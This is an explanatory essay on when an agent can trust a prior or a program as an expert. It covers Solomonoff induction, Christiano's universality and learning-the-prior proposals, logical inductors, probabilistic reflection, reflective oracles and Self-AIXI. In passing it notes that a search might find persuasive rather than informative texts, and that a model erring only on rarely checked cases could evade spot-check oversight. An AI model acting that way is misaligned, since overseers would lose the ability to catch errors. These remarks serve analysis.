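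In the simplest case, the program makes deductions from a few assumptions, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer that can see the data can test this assumption for itself. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the assumption and then observes twenty labels. Each label has a probability of 0.9 under the assumption and 0.5 without it, so together they multiply the odds by 1.8^20, or about 127,000, to about 127 to 1. The overseer can then follow the program's deductions to the same conclusions. It has used the program's record as evidence for a claim about Bob that it can consider separately. The claim "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, until the day it matters" fits the twenty labels equally well, but the overseer can give it a much lower prior probability because it understands the claim.

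A harder case is a program that predicts by simulating physics. The overseer can test the simulated physics against the data in the same way, but it also has to connect the simulated atoms with people and what they know. Christiano suggests searching for hypotheses that link the two levels and keeping those that explain further facts. He doesn't think any of the practical overseers he lists would be universal without additional mechanisms. His view describes what trusting a program through understanding would require, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for programs of any complexity.

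### Priors defined by human judgement

The problems with M arise because its weights depend on program length, which has no connection with what people find plausible. Christiano has a similar concern about neural networks. Training a network implicitly uses a prior, since many networks fit the data and the training favours some over others. People wouldn't endorse this prior, so the network may generalise to new cases in ways they would reject. Christiano proposes taking the prior from human judgement and using the machine only for the search. *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses this proposal in detail.

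Suppose we have labelled data and want labels for new cases of a different kind. The machine searches for a text z, which could contain facts, rules of thumb or explanations. People judge how plausible z is in itself and how probable it makes each known label. The machine looks for the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log2 (human prior for z) + Σ log2 (human probability of each label, given its case and z)

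This has the same form as Solomonoff's score for comparing models, except that a human prior replaces the length of a program. Suppose we have fifty photographs of birds, taken mostly in a forest where woodpeckers happen to appear on cloudy days. One text reads "woodpeckers have red caps". People give it a prior of 1/100, and it gives each label a probability of 0.9. Another reads "the bird is a woodpecker if the sky is grey". Its prior is 1/100,000, and it gives each label a probability of 0.95. The text about the sky fits the labels better by a factor of (0.95/0.9)^50, or about 15, but its prior is 1,000 times lower, so the text about red caps scores about 67 times higher. A search for short programs might well have chosen the rule about the sky, since average brightness is easy to compute, and its predictions would have failed on sunny days.

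People then use the winning text to help them label some of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate those labels. The network doesn't have to generalize from old cases to a new kind of case, because it trains on the same kind of case it will later handle.

The proposal works well when the text is one sentence. To compete with a large neural network, however, z might have to contain more than anyone could read in a lifetime. People could split the job among themselves and their AI assistants, but this helps only if together they can understand everything the text implies, so the proposal still needs something like a universal overseer. A machine that searches for texts with high scores may also find ones that persuade people instead of informing them. The search itself is difficult because it normally works by small adjustments and needs a score that changes gradually, while a single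 "not" can reverse the meaning of a text. *Notes on Learning the Prior* was written to explain difficulties that Geoffrey Irving raised in a later post on learning a smooth version of the prior.

The imitating network also needs checking. People could label a random 1 percent of the new cases themselves and compare their labels with the network's. If the network mislabelled one case in ten, they would soon notice. But if its only mistake were in a case that mattered, there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody had checked that case.

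## Whether trust attaches to the distribution or to its description

If an agent should trust a program only as far as it understands how the program works, it may trust one program and distrust another that outputs exactly the same probabilities. This seems odd, because the agent would make the same decisions using either program. Defenders of the universal distribution M start from the idea that trust should depend on the probabilities themselves. M's regret bound is a property of those probabilities, so it holds however they are defined.

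### Two programs with the same output

Epistemic dominance is the relation in which a judge trusts one set of beliefs even when told about another. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano accepts the odd consequence that this relation depends on how someone describes the beliefs. Two computations can produce the same expectations although a judge trusts only one of them. For example, one computation might do a lot of work to estimate a quantity, while the other contains a number that somebody guessed. Even if the guess happens to be right, the judge can reasonably trust only the computation that did the work.

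In the pi-digit coin example, the computing program works out the 10^100th binary digit of pi and prints 0.9 for heads if the digit is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The guessing program always prints 0.9, so the two programs have the same output if the digit is 1. Suppose the agent defers to the computing program and gives credence 0.5 to each value of the digit. Its credence in heads is then 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. That credence rises to 0.9 if the agent supposes that the computing program prints 0.9, but stays at 0.55 if it supposes that the guessing program does, because it already knew what the guessing program prints.

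Suppose the agent can let either program place an even-odds bet of one dollar on the first toss. It expects to gain 70 cents from the computing program's bet, the same as if it ran the program itself. The guessing program always bets on heads, as the agent would without knowing the digit, so the agent expects to gain only 10 cents from that bet. The agent should therefore pay up to 60 cents to have the computing program place the bet instead, even though the two programs may place the same bet.

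The agent can have this preference only because it doesn't know the digit. If a coherent agent is certain that two programs have the same output, supposing that one outputs q amounts to supposing that the other does, so the agent can't defer to one and not the other. If the agent's credence that the two programs agree is r, its credence in heads is 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r), which rises gradually from 0.55 when r is 0.5 to 0.83 when r is 0.9 and 0.9 when r is 1.

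M's history contains a similar transfer of trust. Averaging all machines' predictions yields the same class of distributions as feeding random bits to a universal machine. Someone who finds the average a sensible prior therefore can't consistently trust only the average, even if they see no other reason to care about the universal machine's output.

An agent may still prefer the computing program because it is easier to extend. If the agent later needs the next digit of pi, it can change one number in that program, whereas someone would have to guess again for the other program. But this advantage concerns outputs on which the programs may differ, so it doesn't justify treating identical outputs differently.

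### How the agent names the expert

Mahtani (2016), in *Deference, respect and intensionality*, makes a similar point about deference to people. She argues that deference is an intensional relation, meaning it can depend on how we pick out the people involved, not just on who they are. In one of her examples, a student, Tom, knows that Professor Smart is perfectly rational, shares his priors, and has all his evidence and more. Smart also secretly delivers messages on campus in a gorilla costume, under the name Gus. Tom should defer to Smart but has no reason to defer to Gus.

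Tom's problem would disappear if he learned that Smart and Gus were the same person. Mahtani's card game, The Mug, is harder because the name gives the agent information that the expert lacks. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, describes a version from Mahtani's later book. A dealer secretly picks one of three players, Alice, Bob and Carol, to be the mug and another to be the lucky player. The mug gets a joker and the lucky player gets an ace. A fair coin toss decides whether the remaining player gets a joker or an ace.

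Before looking at their cards, all the players have a credence of 1/2 that the dealer has dealt two aces. A player who sees a joker should lower this to 1/3, because each player is twice as likely to get a joker when there are two jokers as when there is one. A player who sees an ace should raise it to 2/3.

Alice knows in advance that the mug will see a joker and end up with a credence of 1/3. The mug will have all of Alice's current evidence, plus a look at one card. If she should defer to anyone who reasons as she does and has more evidence, it seems she should lower her credence to 1/3 before anyone turns over a card. But the same argument, applied to the lucky player, implies that she should raise it to 2/3. She can't do both, and she clearly shouldn't do either.

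Mahtani thinks the problem arises because the mug doesn't know who the mug is. Suppose Bob is the mug. If Alice learned only that Bob had a joker, her credence would move to 1/3, as his does. If she also learned that Bob was the mug, her credence would return to 1/2, because the mug always gets a joker. So, according to Mahtani, Alice should defer to an expert under a particular name only if the expert knows that the name applies, or wouldn't change their credence on finding out that it does. Alice can defer to Bob as "Bob", even if he is the mug, because she doesn't know which card he will see, and the credences he might end up with average 1/2.

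Bovens proposes a simpler repair, in which an agent that respects several experts averages their credences. Alice then averages the mug's 1/3 and the lucky player's 2/3 and stays at 1/2. He leaves out the third player because Alice doesn't know which card that player will see. But his repair seems to work only because the game is symmetrical. Suppose there are two players, a mug who gets a joker and another player whose card depends on the coin. Each starts with a credence of 1/2 that the dealer has dealt an ace, and a player who sees a joker moves to 1/3. If Alice again leaves out the player whose card she can't predict, she wrongly adopts the mug's 1/3. Including the other player, whose expected credence is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, would bring the average back to 1/2. Mahtani's condition gives the right answer without any decision about whom to include.

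The same problem arises for programs. Suppose three programs replace the players, and each reads one card and prints 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can defer to each program when it identifies the program by file name. It shouldn't defer to "the program with the lowest output", because it knows before running anything that this program will print 1/3. Someone who searches through many programs and keeps the one with the most striking result is also identifying a program by a description of its output, and that output isn't adjusted for the selection.

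Some claims also mean different things for the agent and the expert. *Expert Deference De Se* gives the example of a patient, who shouldn't match the doctor's credence in "I am sick", because the doctor's credence is about the doctor. Similarly, the agent shouldn't simply adopt a program's probability for "the next bit is 1" if the program and the agent are predicting different bits.

The description of a distribution can make trust in it automatic. *Deference Done Right* lists evidential, or logical, probabilities among the experts to which people might defer, along with objective chances and their own future credences. An agent can hardly go wrong by deferring to "the probabilities that the evidence supports", but it can't find a single number from that description alone. If the description is "the program in this file", the agent may be able to run the program but has no reason to trust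 the result. An argument for using a program as a prior has to connect a description that deserves trust to one that the agent can use to compute probabilities.

### A clause that never takes effect

An agent can sometimes remove its distrust of a description by computing more. Scott Garrabrant found a case in which no amount of computing would be enough. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether a logical inductor can trust the prices it will reach in the limit. The self-trust theorem covers only later days that a program can specify, such as day 2^n, and no program computes the limiting prices. Garrabrant asks for an inductor over Peano arithmetic with two properties, for every sentence φ:

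1. Peano arithmetic proves that the price of φ has a limit between 0 and 1.
2. The inductor's expectation on day n of that limit comes to match its price for φ on day n as n grows.

The first property is easy to arrange alone. The usual proof that prices settle assumes that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So Garrabrant adds a clause to the algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. Arithmetic can now prove that the limit exists, because the usual proof covers the consistent case and the limit is 0 in the other. If arithmetic is consistent, the clause never takes effect, and the new algorithm sets the same prices as the old one.

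But the second property fails. Consider a tautology such as "φ or not φ", whose price approaches 1. According to the inductor's probabilities, the limit of that price is 1 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Its expectation of the limit therefore approaches its limiting probability that arithmetic is consistent. That probability is below 1 because the axioms neither prove nor refute consistency. If it is 0.95, the inductor's price for the tautology approaches 1 while its expectation of the limiting price approaches 0.95.

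This doubt about consistency affects only the limit, not any later day that the inductor can specify. For example, the inductor learns to expect that no contradiction will appear by day 2^n, so its expectation of the tautology's price on that day approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe an inductor's trust in its deductive process as finitary.

The content of the clause matters even though the clause never runs. If it set all prices to 1 instead of 0, the inductor's expected limiting price would be 1 for the tautology, but 0.05 instead of 0 for a contradiction. Both algorithms always set the same prices if arithmetic is consistent, so the difference comes only from their descriptions. The inductor can't prove that they agree, because that would amount to proving that arithmetic is consistent.

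Garrabrant suggested looking at a deductive process that adds a sentence only if it is consistent, by elementary logic, with the sentences already there. A commenter tried a similar process which, if a contradiction ever appears, continues by adding the alphabetically first sentence consistent with the earlier ones, then the next, and so on. Arithmetic can then prove that the prices converge whether or not a contradiction appears, and they don't all fall to 0. The commenter argued that, for any margin of error, arithmetic also proves for all but finitely many days that the day's price is within that margin of its limit, so the inductor would learn to expect this.

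The commenter later added a note that this step is false, probably because a proof that prices eventually settle need not identify a day by which they have. The commenter reported a modified proof for arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, but thought this proof suggested that the construction was broken. An earlier idea, to freeze the prices when a contradiction appears, had also failed. If arithmetic were inconsistent, the limit would be the price on some future day, but the inductor couldn't defer to that day because arithmetic doesn't prove that a program can compute which day it is.

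The same commenter offered a proof that supposing arithmetic is consistent doesn't change the price the inductor expects for any later day it can specify. If the proof is right, doubts about consistency do no harm before the limit. Nobody seems to have published an answer to Garrabrant's original question.

The limiting prices also fail the logical induction criterion if a market sets them too early. Suppose a market charged the limiting price for every sentence from the first day, so that every theorem cost $1 immediately. Each day, a trader could sell one share of a new theorem with a very long proof. The trader could never lose, because the share is worth exactly $1. But until the proof appears, some labellings of the sentences make the theorem false, and on those labellings the trader has gained $1. If the trader sells shares faster than the proofs arrive, its possible gains grow without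 limit, which counts as exploitation even though it never collects a profit. Whether a market meets the criterion therefore depends on when it sets its prices relative to when proofs appear, and not just on whether it has the right distribution.

### Updating after one head

An agent that calls the pi-digit program's output its prior might regard the program as an expert on the coin, or it might simply stipulate that its prior is whatever the program prints. Both kinds of agent start with a credence of 0.55 in heads, but they respond differently to evidence. The comparison below isn't from the literature and uses only the deference equation and the ordinary rules of probability.

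If the first toss lands heads, the agent that regards the program as an expert takes this as evidence about pi. As before, its credence that the digit is 1 rises to about 0.818, and its credence in a second head rises to about 0.773.

The stipulating agent reasons that a coin toss can't reveal anything about pi. It keeps a credence of 0.5 in each digit and updates each candidate prior separately. The tosses are independent under both candidates, so the 0.9 and the 0.2 stay as they are:

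new credence in a second head = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

For any evidence B and any claim A, the two methods are:

- expert: C(A | B) = Σ C(output = q) × q(A and B) / Σ C(output = q) × q(B)
- stipulation: new C(A) = Σ C(output = q) × q(A | B)

The expert method follows from what Gallow calls global deference. It gives more weight to the candidates that predicted B well, while stipulation leaves the weights alone. The gap grows as heads accumulate:

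| Heads in a row | Expert method: credence that the digit is 1 | Expert method: next toss is heads | Stipulation: next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.867 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.55 |

The stipulating agent would still be at 0.55 after a thousand heads. A bookmaker can also take its money. Before the first toss, the agent's credence in two heads is 0.425, so the bookmaker can proceed as follows:

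1. Before the first toss, the agent pays 42.5 cents for a ticket worth $1 if both tosses land heads.
2. Also before the first toss, it sells a ticket that pays 55 cents if the first toss lands heads. At a credence of 0.55, the fair price is 30.25 cents.
3. If the first toss lands heads, the agent pays out 55 cents. Its own ticket is now a bet on the second toss, and it sells this ticket back for 55 cents. Its total loss is 42.5 − 30.25 = 12.25 cents.
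4. If the first toss lands tails, the agent's ticket is worthless and it has nothing to pay out. It has again lost 12.25 cents.

Even before the first toss, the bookmaker can ask for a price on a conditional bet that the second toss lands heads, which is cancelled if the first lands tails. An agent that plans to update by stipulation will quote 55 cents, while its other two prices imply 0.425/0.55, or about 77 cents. If the agent sells this conditional bet for 55 cents and makes the trades in the first two steps, it loses 12.25 cents whatever happens. All these bets settle after two tosses, even though nobody will ever compute the digit.

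The agent could protect itself by lowering its price for two heads to 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25 cents. It would then be treating the tosses as independent, and its prices would be coherent, but it would no longer be deferring to the program. The deference equation requires a credence of 0.45 in "the digit is 1 and the first toss lands heads". Dividing this by 0.55, the credence in heads, gives a credence of 0.818 that the digit is 1 given that the first toss lands heads. An agent that satisfies the equation and updates by conditioning therefore can't also hold that the toss is irrelevant to pi.

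The stipulating agent's 0.55 is the right answer to a question about the program's output, not about the coin. Suppose a contract pays the program's probability for heads in dollars, however the coin lands. Someone who thinks the program has no connection with the coin should value the contract at 55 cents, and seeing a head shouldn't change that. But the same person could have any credence in heads. The model Roussos proposes can't represent opinions about the program's output, so an agent that used it while waiting for the output couldn't learn about the output from the coin.

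With M, the choice of method matters less in the long run. If every candidate for M's output is itself a mixture that learns from the data, the candidates' predictions will usually converge, so the agent's weighting of them will matter little. Early predictions could still differ as much as they do for the coin.

### Knowing an action and knowing the rule

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that could modify itself would choose not to because it trusts its later decisions. Their notation distinguishes knowing a description from knowing what it describes. The symbol π\* is the agent's own name for its policy, which assigns an action to each observation. Inside the agent's expectations, "π\*(o) = a" means roughly "I do a when I observe o".

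Corner quotation marks around an expression mean that we should work out its value first and put the result in its place. The paper compares this to a template in the programming language Python, where "Hello, {username}" becomes "Hello, Alice". Without the marks, the agent supposes only that it does whatever the expression picks out. We can apply the device to the pi-digit program. Let v be the number that the program prints, and suppose that the digit is in fact 1:

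C(heads | the program prints ⌜v⌝) = C(heads | the program prints 0.9) = 0.9

C(heads | the program prints v) = C(heads) = 0.55

In the second line, the agent supposes only that the program prints what it prints, which it knew already.

Demski and colleagues want their results to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, which says that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what the trusted party will do. A simple theorem about trust holds for an agent that computes its whole policy at once, but they find this unsatisfying because the agent has no unknown decisions left to trust. Their Theorem 3 concerns an agent that works out one action at a time, choosing the action with the highest expected utility according to its prior. The agent is certain that its later actions will be whatever this rule outputs, without quotation marks, but it may have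 no idea which actions those are.

Suppose a robot could use a soldering iron today to force itself to press a green button tomorrow. Theorem 3 implies that the robot never strictly prefers to do this, given certain assumptions. The proof compares the expected utilities of six options, each at least as good as the one before:

1. The robot solders its circuits today.
2. It pretends to solder, and presses green tomorrow anyway. This is exactly as good as soldering, because the paper assumes that the outcome depends only on outward behaviour.
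3. It takes the best combination of a specific action today, other than self-modification, and a specific action tomorrow.
4. It takes the best specific action today, and tomorrow it does whatever the search for the best combination picks out.
5. It takes the best specific action today, and tomorrow it does whatever its own rule outputs. This is equally good, because the paper assumes the robot is certain that tomorrow's best action taken alone is also part of the best combination.
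6. It takes the best specific action today. This is equally good too, because the robot was already certain that it would follow its rule.

The paper also assumes that each self-modification changes only one other action and can't force further self-modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction could be relaxed considerably.

Moving from option 3 to option 4 removes the quotation marks from tomorrow's action. This requires an assumption that the paper calls Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent must expect at least as much from "whatever the search picks out" as from the best specific combination. Without this assumption, the robot could expect more from forcing itself to press green than from leaving tomorrow's decision to its rule. This could happen if the best combination includes pressing green and is worth 10, but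 the robot hasn't compared the options and expects only 8 from whatever the search picks out.

Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. An earlier variant of the theorem, given in an appendix, maximises over one action instead of a pair but needs a similar assumption. They note that an agent with expectations about its own expectations needs a probability distribution that assigns probabilities to statements about itself, and that the known framework for this isn't computationally feasible.

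The assumption is more plausible when the rule will use a computation that the agent hasn't done. In the betting example, the best bet the agent can name is heads, which is worth 10 cents to it. "Whatever the computing program picks" is worth 70 cents, because the program will have found the digit. This is what Dorst and colleagues call Value, the condition that an agent would rather have an expert's probabilities decide than its own. Theorem 3 shows that an agent that expects this of its own later decisions has no reason to modify itself, but it doesn't explain why an agent should expect it.

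### What the five views must hold

Defenders of M have to trust the distribution rather than its description. Dominance and the regret bound hold whether M is defined with random programs or with an average, so they can't be reasons to prefer one definition. This view runs into difficulty because a limited agent has only the definition and has to form expectations about M under that description.

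Sceptics who say that no uncomputable prior can guide anyone must hold that the description matters in one respect, the time it takes to get a number out of it. They can accept that the guessing program and the computing program have the same output and still say that only the guessing program provides a usable probability. But they can't conclude that the computing program is useless, since the agent can arrive at 0.55 from its own opinions about the digit.

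Anyone who treats a program as an expert has to trust it under a particular name, because the deference equation conditions on what "the program" outputs. They need Mahtani's restriction on names, and they have to accept that a coin toss can be evidence about pi. They also have to allow the agent to be logically uncertain, because an agent that knew the digit would have no reason to treat the two programs differently.

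A record consists of outputs and the times at which they appeared, so two programs that give the same outputs at the same times have the same record. Someone who trusts programs only because of their records must trust both equally. This seems wrong when one of them only made a lucky guess about a single question, although a defender can reply that one question isn't much of a record.

Christiano's view gives the description the largest role, and anyone who holds it has to explain what is wrong with a hard-coded guess once the agent knows that the guess matches the result of doing the work. I think nothing is wrong with such a guess. A counterexample would have to be an agent that knows two programs agree on every question it will ask, and still reasonably bets differently on their outputs. A coherent agent that defers to one of the programs can't do this.

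This leaves the question of how an agent should treat two descriptions before it knows whether they agree, and an answer to Garrabrant's question would help. An inductor with both of his properties, proving that its limiting prices exist and expecting them to match its current ones, would show that a process can trust a distribution it can define but never compute. A proof that no such inductor exists would mean that no way of writing the algorithm gives an inductor both properties.

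## Programs whose output depends on the agent that trusts them

In the pi-digit coin example, the digit doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Other programs react to the people who consult them. If a traffic forecast assigns a high probability to a jam on the bridge, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. Reasoners inside M who know someone is consulting them could also adapt their output to that person. In these cases, the agent wants to base its credence on the output, but the program has no definite output until the agent has a credence.

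Let A be the claim that a certain coin lands heads. Suppose a program reads the agent's exact credence p in A and prints 0.1 if p is at least 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. It then tosses the coin, which lands heads with the printed probability. The printed number is the true chance of A, so the agent could not have a better expert on A. If the agent knows both the code and its own credence, it can work out the printed number, and the deference equation requires p to equal that number. No credence satisfies this requirement, because the program prints only 0.1 or 0.9, and it prints 0.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.1 when p is 0.9.

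Every exact credence therefore differs from the chance of heads by at least 0.4. With a credence of 0.5, the agent would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, although the ticket is worth 10 cents. With a credence of 0.49, it would sell the same ticket for 49 cents, although the ticket is then worth 90 cents.

A fixed point is a credence that the program prints back when it reads that credence. This threshold program has none, but small changes to it produce one, two or infinitely many:

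| What the program prints | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | none |
| 1 − p | 0.5 |
| 0.9 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| p | every credence |

An agent can fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. If it starts at 0.3 and repeatedly adopts the second program's output, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. Moving halfway towards the output instead would take it to the fixed point, 0.5, in one step. The third program is self-fulfilling, and the deference equation gives the agent no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.1.

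The program that prints 1 − p has a fixed point because its output changes continuously with p, so its graph must cross the line where output equals input. The threshold program has no fixed point because its graph jumps over that line at 0.5. We could replace the jump with a steep slope, from 0.9 at p = 0.49 down to 0.1 at p = 0.51, and 0.5 would become a fixed point. But an error of 0.001 in the agent's credence would change the output by 0.04.

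We can also keep the jump and fill it in, by letting the output at exactly 0.5 be any weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9, including 0.5 itself. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this to maps that assign each point a set of values. On a suitable domain, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, some point belongs to the set assigned to it if each assigned set is non-empty and contains every weighted average of its members, and the map's graph includes all its boundary points. The average at 0.5 could represent the agent's uncertainty about its own credence, or randomness in the answer the program gets when it queries that credence.

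### The probabilistic reflection principle

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences. With such a predicate, one could write "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around this by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley.)

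Logicians usually respond to Tarski by discussing a language's truths only in a richer language, or by treating some sentences as undefined, meaning neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors find the second response unsatisfying because the language can't express which sentences are undefined, and many harmless sentences about self-reference become undefined too. Their alternative is to use probabilities. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol for a function P that assigns probabilities to the language's sentences, including sentences about P.

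P can't be certain of every exact truth about itself. Let G be the sentence "P gives G a probability below 1". If P(G) is 1, then P would have to be certain that G is false. If P(G) is below 1, then P would have to be certain of that, and so certain of G. Both cases lead to a contradiction. The authors therefore require certainty only about open intervals, which leave out their endpoints:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b

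For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and the same holds for any narrower interval with 0.7 strictly inside it. P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.7.

An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own credence can defer to the threshold program without contradiction. Suppose the agent's credence in A is 0.5. The agent is certain that its credence lies within a millionth of 0.5, but it gives equal probability to its being slightly below 0.5 and to its being 0.5 or more. It therefore gives equal probability to the outputs 0.9 and 0.1, and their average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches its credence in A. The deference equation holds for each possible output, and the contradiction disappears because the agent can't tell which output it will cause.

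The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's theorem:

1. Consider all coherent assignments of probabilities that give the theory's axioms probability 1. The average of any two of them is another one.
2. For each assignment P, list all the true statements of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".
3. Let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give every statement on this list probability 1. This set is never empty, because the statements are consistent with one another. They all hold if the symbol for P stands for P itself.
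4. The graph of F has no missing edges. If a series of assignments approaches P, and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on their probabilities for φ do too. Any limit of members of their sets therefore gives the statement probability 1. This step needs open intervals, since probabilities could approach the endpoint of a closed interval from outside it.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to F(P). This P is certain of every true interval statement about itself.

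The proof doesn't give a method for finding P, and no program could compute it, because P is coherent over arithmetic and Gödel's theorem rules that out for every computable distribution. The agent's doubt about its own credence is odd if the numbers are taken literally. A credence of exactly 0.5 is at least 0.5, so a program that could read it would print 0.1. But no program can read P's exact values, because no program can compute P. The principle therefore shows that an agent can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities, but it doesn't give a limited agent any probabilities to use.

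### Random answers at the threshold

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. If each could predict the other's definite choice, the player who was going to lose would switch. A halting oracle, which determines whether ordinary programs stop, doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that consult the same oracle.

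A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves query it. Given a program that prints 0 or 1 and a threshold t, the oracle must answer yes if the program prints 1 with probability greater than t, and no if the probability is less than t. If the probability is exactly t, the oracle may answer at random. It answers each question independently, even a repeated one.

Suppose the threshold program asks the oracle whether heads has a probability above 0.5, instead of reading the agent's credence. It prints 0.1 after a yes and 0.9 after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability x:

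chance of heads = 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x

If this chance were above 0.5, the oracle would have to say yes every time, but then the chance would be 0.1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would have to say no every time, and the chance would be 0.9. So the chance and x must both be 0.5. Yes and no aren't always equally likely. If the program printed 0.2 instead of 0.1 after a yes, the same calculation would give x = 4/7.

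An agent that gets its credence from the oracle now has a credence of 0.5, which is correct because the program prints each number half the time. A bookmaker with access to the same oracle gains nothing by asking it what the program will print, since the answer would be independent of the answer the program receives.

The existence proof again relies on a fixed point, this time for two lists of probabilities. One gives the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question, and the other each program's probability of printing 1. The two lists must be consistent at each step of computation. For example, if a program is about to consult the oracle, its probability of printing 1 must be the average of the probabilities for the two programs it could become, weighted by the oracle's chances of answering yes and no.

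Fallenstein and colleagues also show how an agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the expected utility is 0.8 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 0. The agent describes a program that prints 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6, asks whether this probability exceeds 0.5, and takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes. The agent doesn't need to calculate the utilities, because the program can contain a model of the world, including other agents, and the oracle's answer takes the whole program into account. When several agents choose this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time.

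Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The definition therefore doesn't determine which solution holds when there are several. For the self-fulfilling program in the table, one reflective oracle always answers yes, which makes the chance of heads 0.9, another always answers no, which makes it 0.1, and a third answers at random, which makes it 0.5. An agent that defers to "the probability according to a reflective oracle" doesn't have a definite credence in heads until someone specifies the oracle.

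### Grains of truth

Fallenstein and colleagues suggested using these oracles in a version of Solomonoff induction that could predict a world containing the predictor. M's guarantees don't cover such a world, because its regret bound holds against computable predictors, and anything in the world that uses M is outside that class. The same difficulty has a long history in game theory. A player who updates by conditioning learns to predict its opponents if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives their actual strategies positive probability. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

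Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. One example in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round and then defect, but defect forever as soon as the other player does. A player who expects the other to defect first in round 10 may do best to defect in round 9, which is another strategy in the class. For the class of all computable strategies, however, the best response may not be computable, in which case it is outside the class.

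*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a particular reflective oracle. If a program might get stuck, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible next actions, so every program yields a proper distribution. A player can find a probability by repeated halving, asking the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then whether it exceeds 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to a range of less than a thousandth. A mixture of all these strategies is therefore also in the class. For each strategy, the mixture assigns any sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy assigns it, just as M does for its components.

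Putnam's recipe no longer defeats the mixture. A program can follow the recipe by querying the oracle on whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then writing the less likely bit. This program is also in the class, so the mixture's regret against it has a fixed limit. Whenever the mixture gives one bit a higher probability than the other, it loses at least one bit and the program loses none, so on average this can happen only a limited number of times. At all other steps, the mixture gives exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer is random. The recipe therefore produces something close to coin tosses, for which 1/2 is the right prediction.

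With this class, Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, they need a method called Thompson sampling. Each player draws a hypothesis about its environment with probability equal to its current credence in it, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best response then approaches 1. Older impossibility results don't apply because they assume that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions the random strategy might take, and some strategies that consult the oracle have no such counterpart.

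Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable for programs that print two symbols. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to larger alphabets. The resulting strategies are limit-computable, as are M's predictions of the next bit, and in both cases nobody can tell when an estimate has settled.

The more troubling assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Two players could have different reflective oracles, and a self-fulfilling program could give heads a probability of 0.9 with one oracle and 0.1 with the other. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify for people. They consider it more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. The single agent is the relevant case here, because an agent that relies on a program whose output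 depends on that agent is trying to predict itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, plans its actions using a version of M but doesn't predict its own behaviour. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions as well as its environment and chooses the next action that looks best given those predictions. Their argument that it comes to act like AIXI requires a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI. They didn't construct one, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles. The argument is still incomplete, because it also assumes that the agent behaves reasonably in situations its own policy would avoid, and nobody has shown this for any class of policies and environments.

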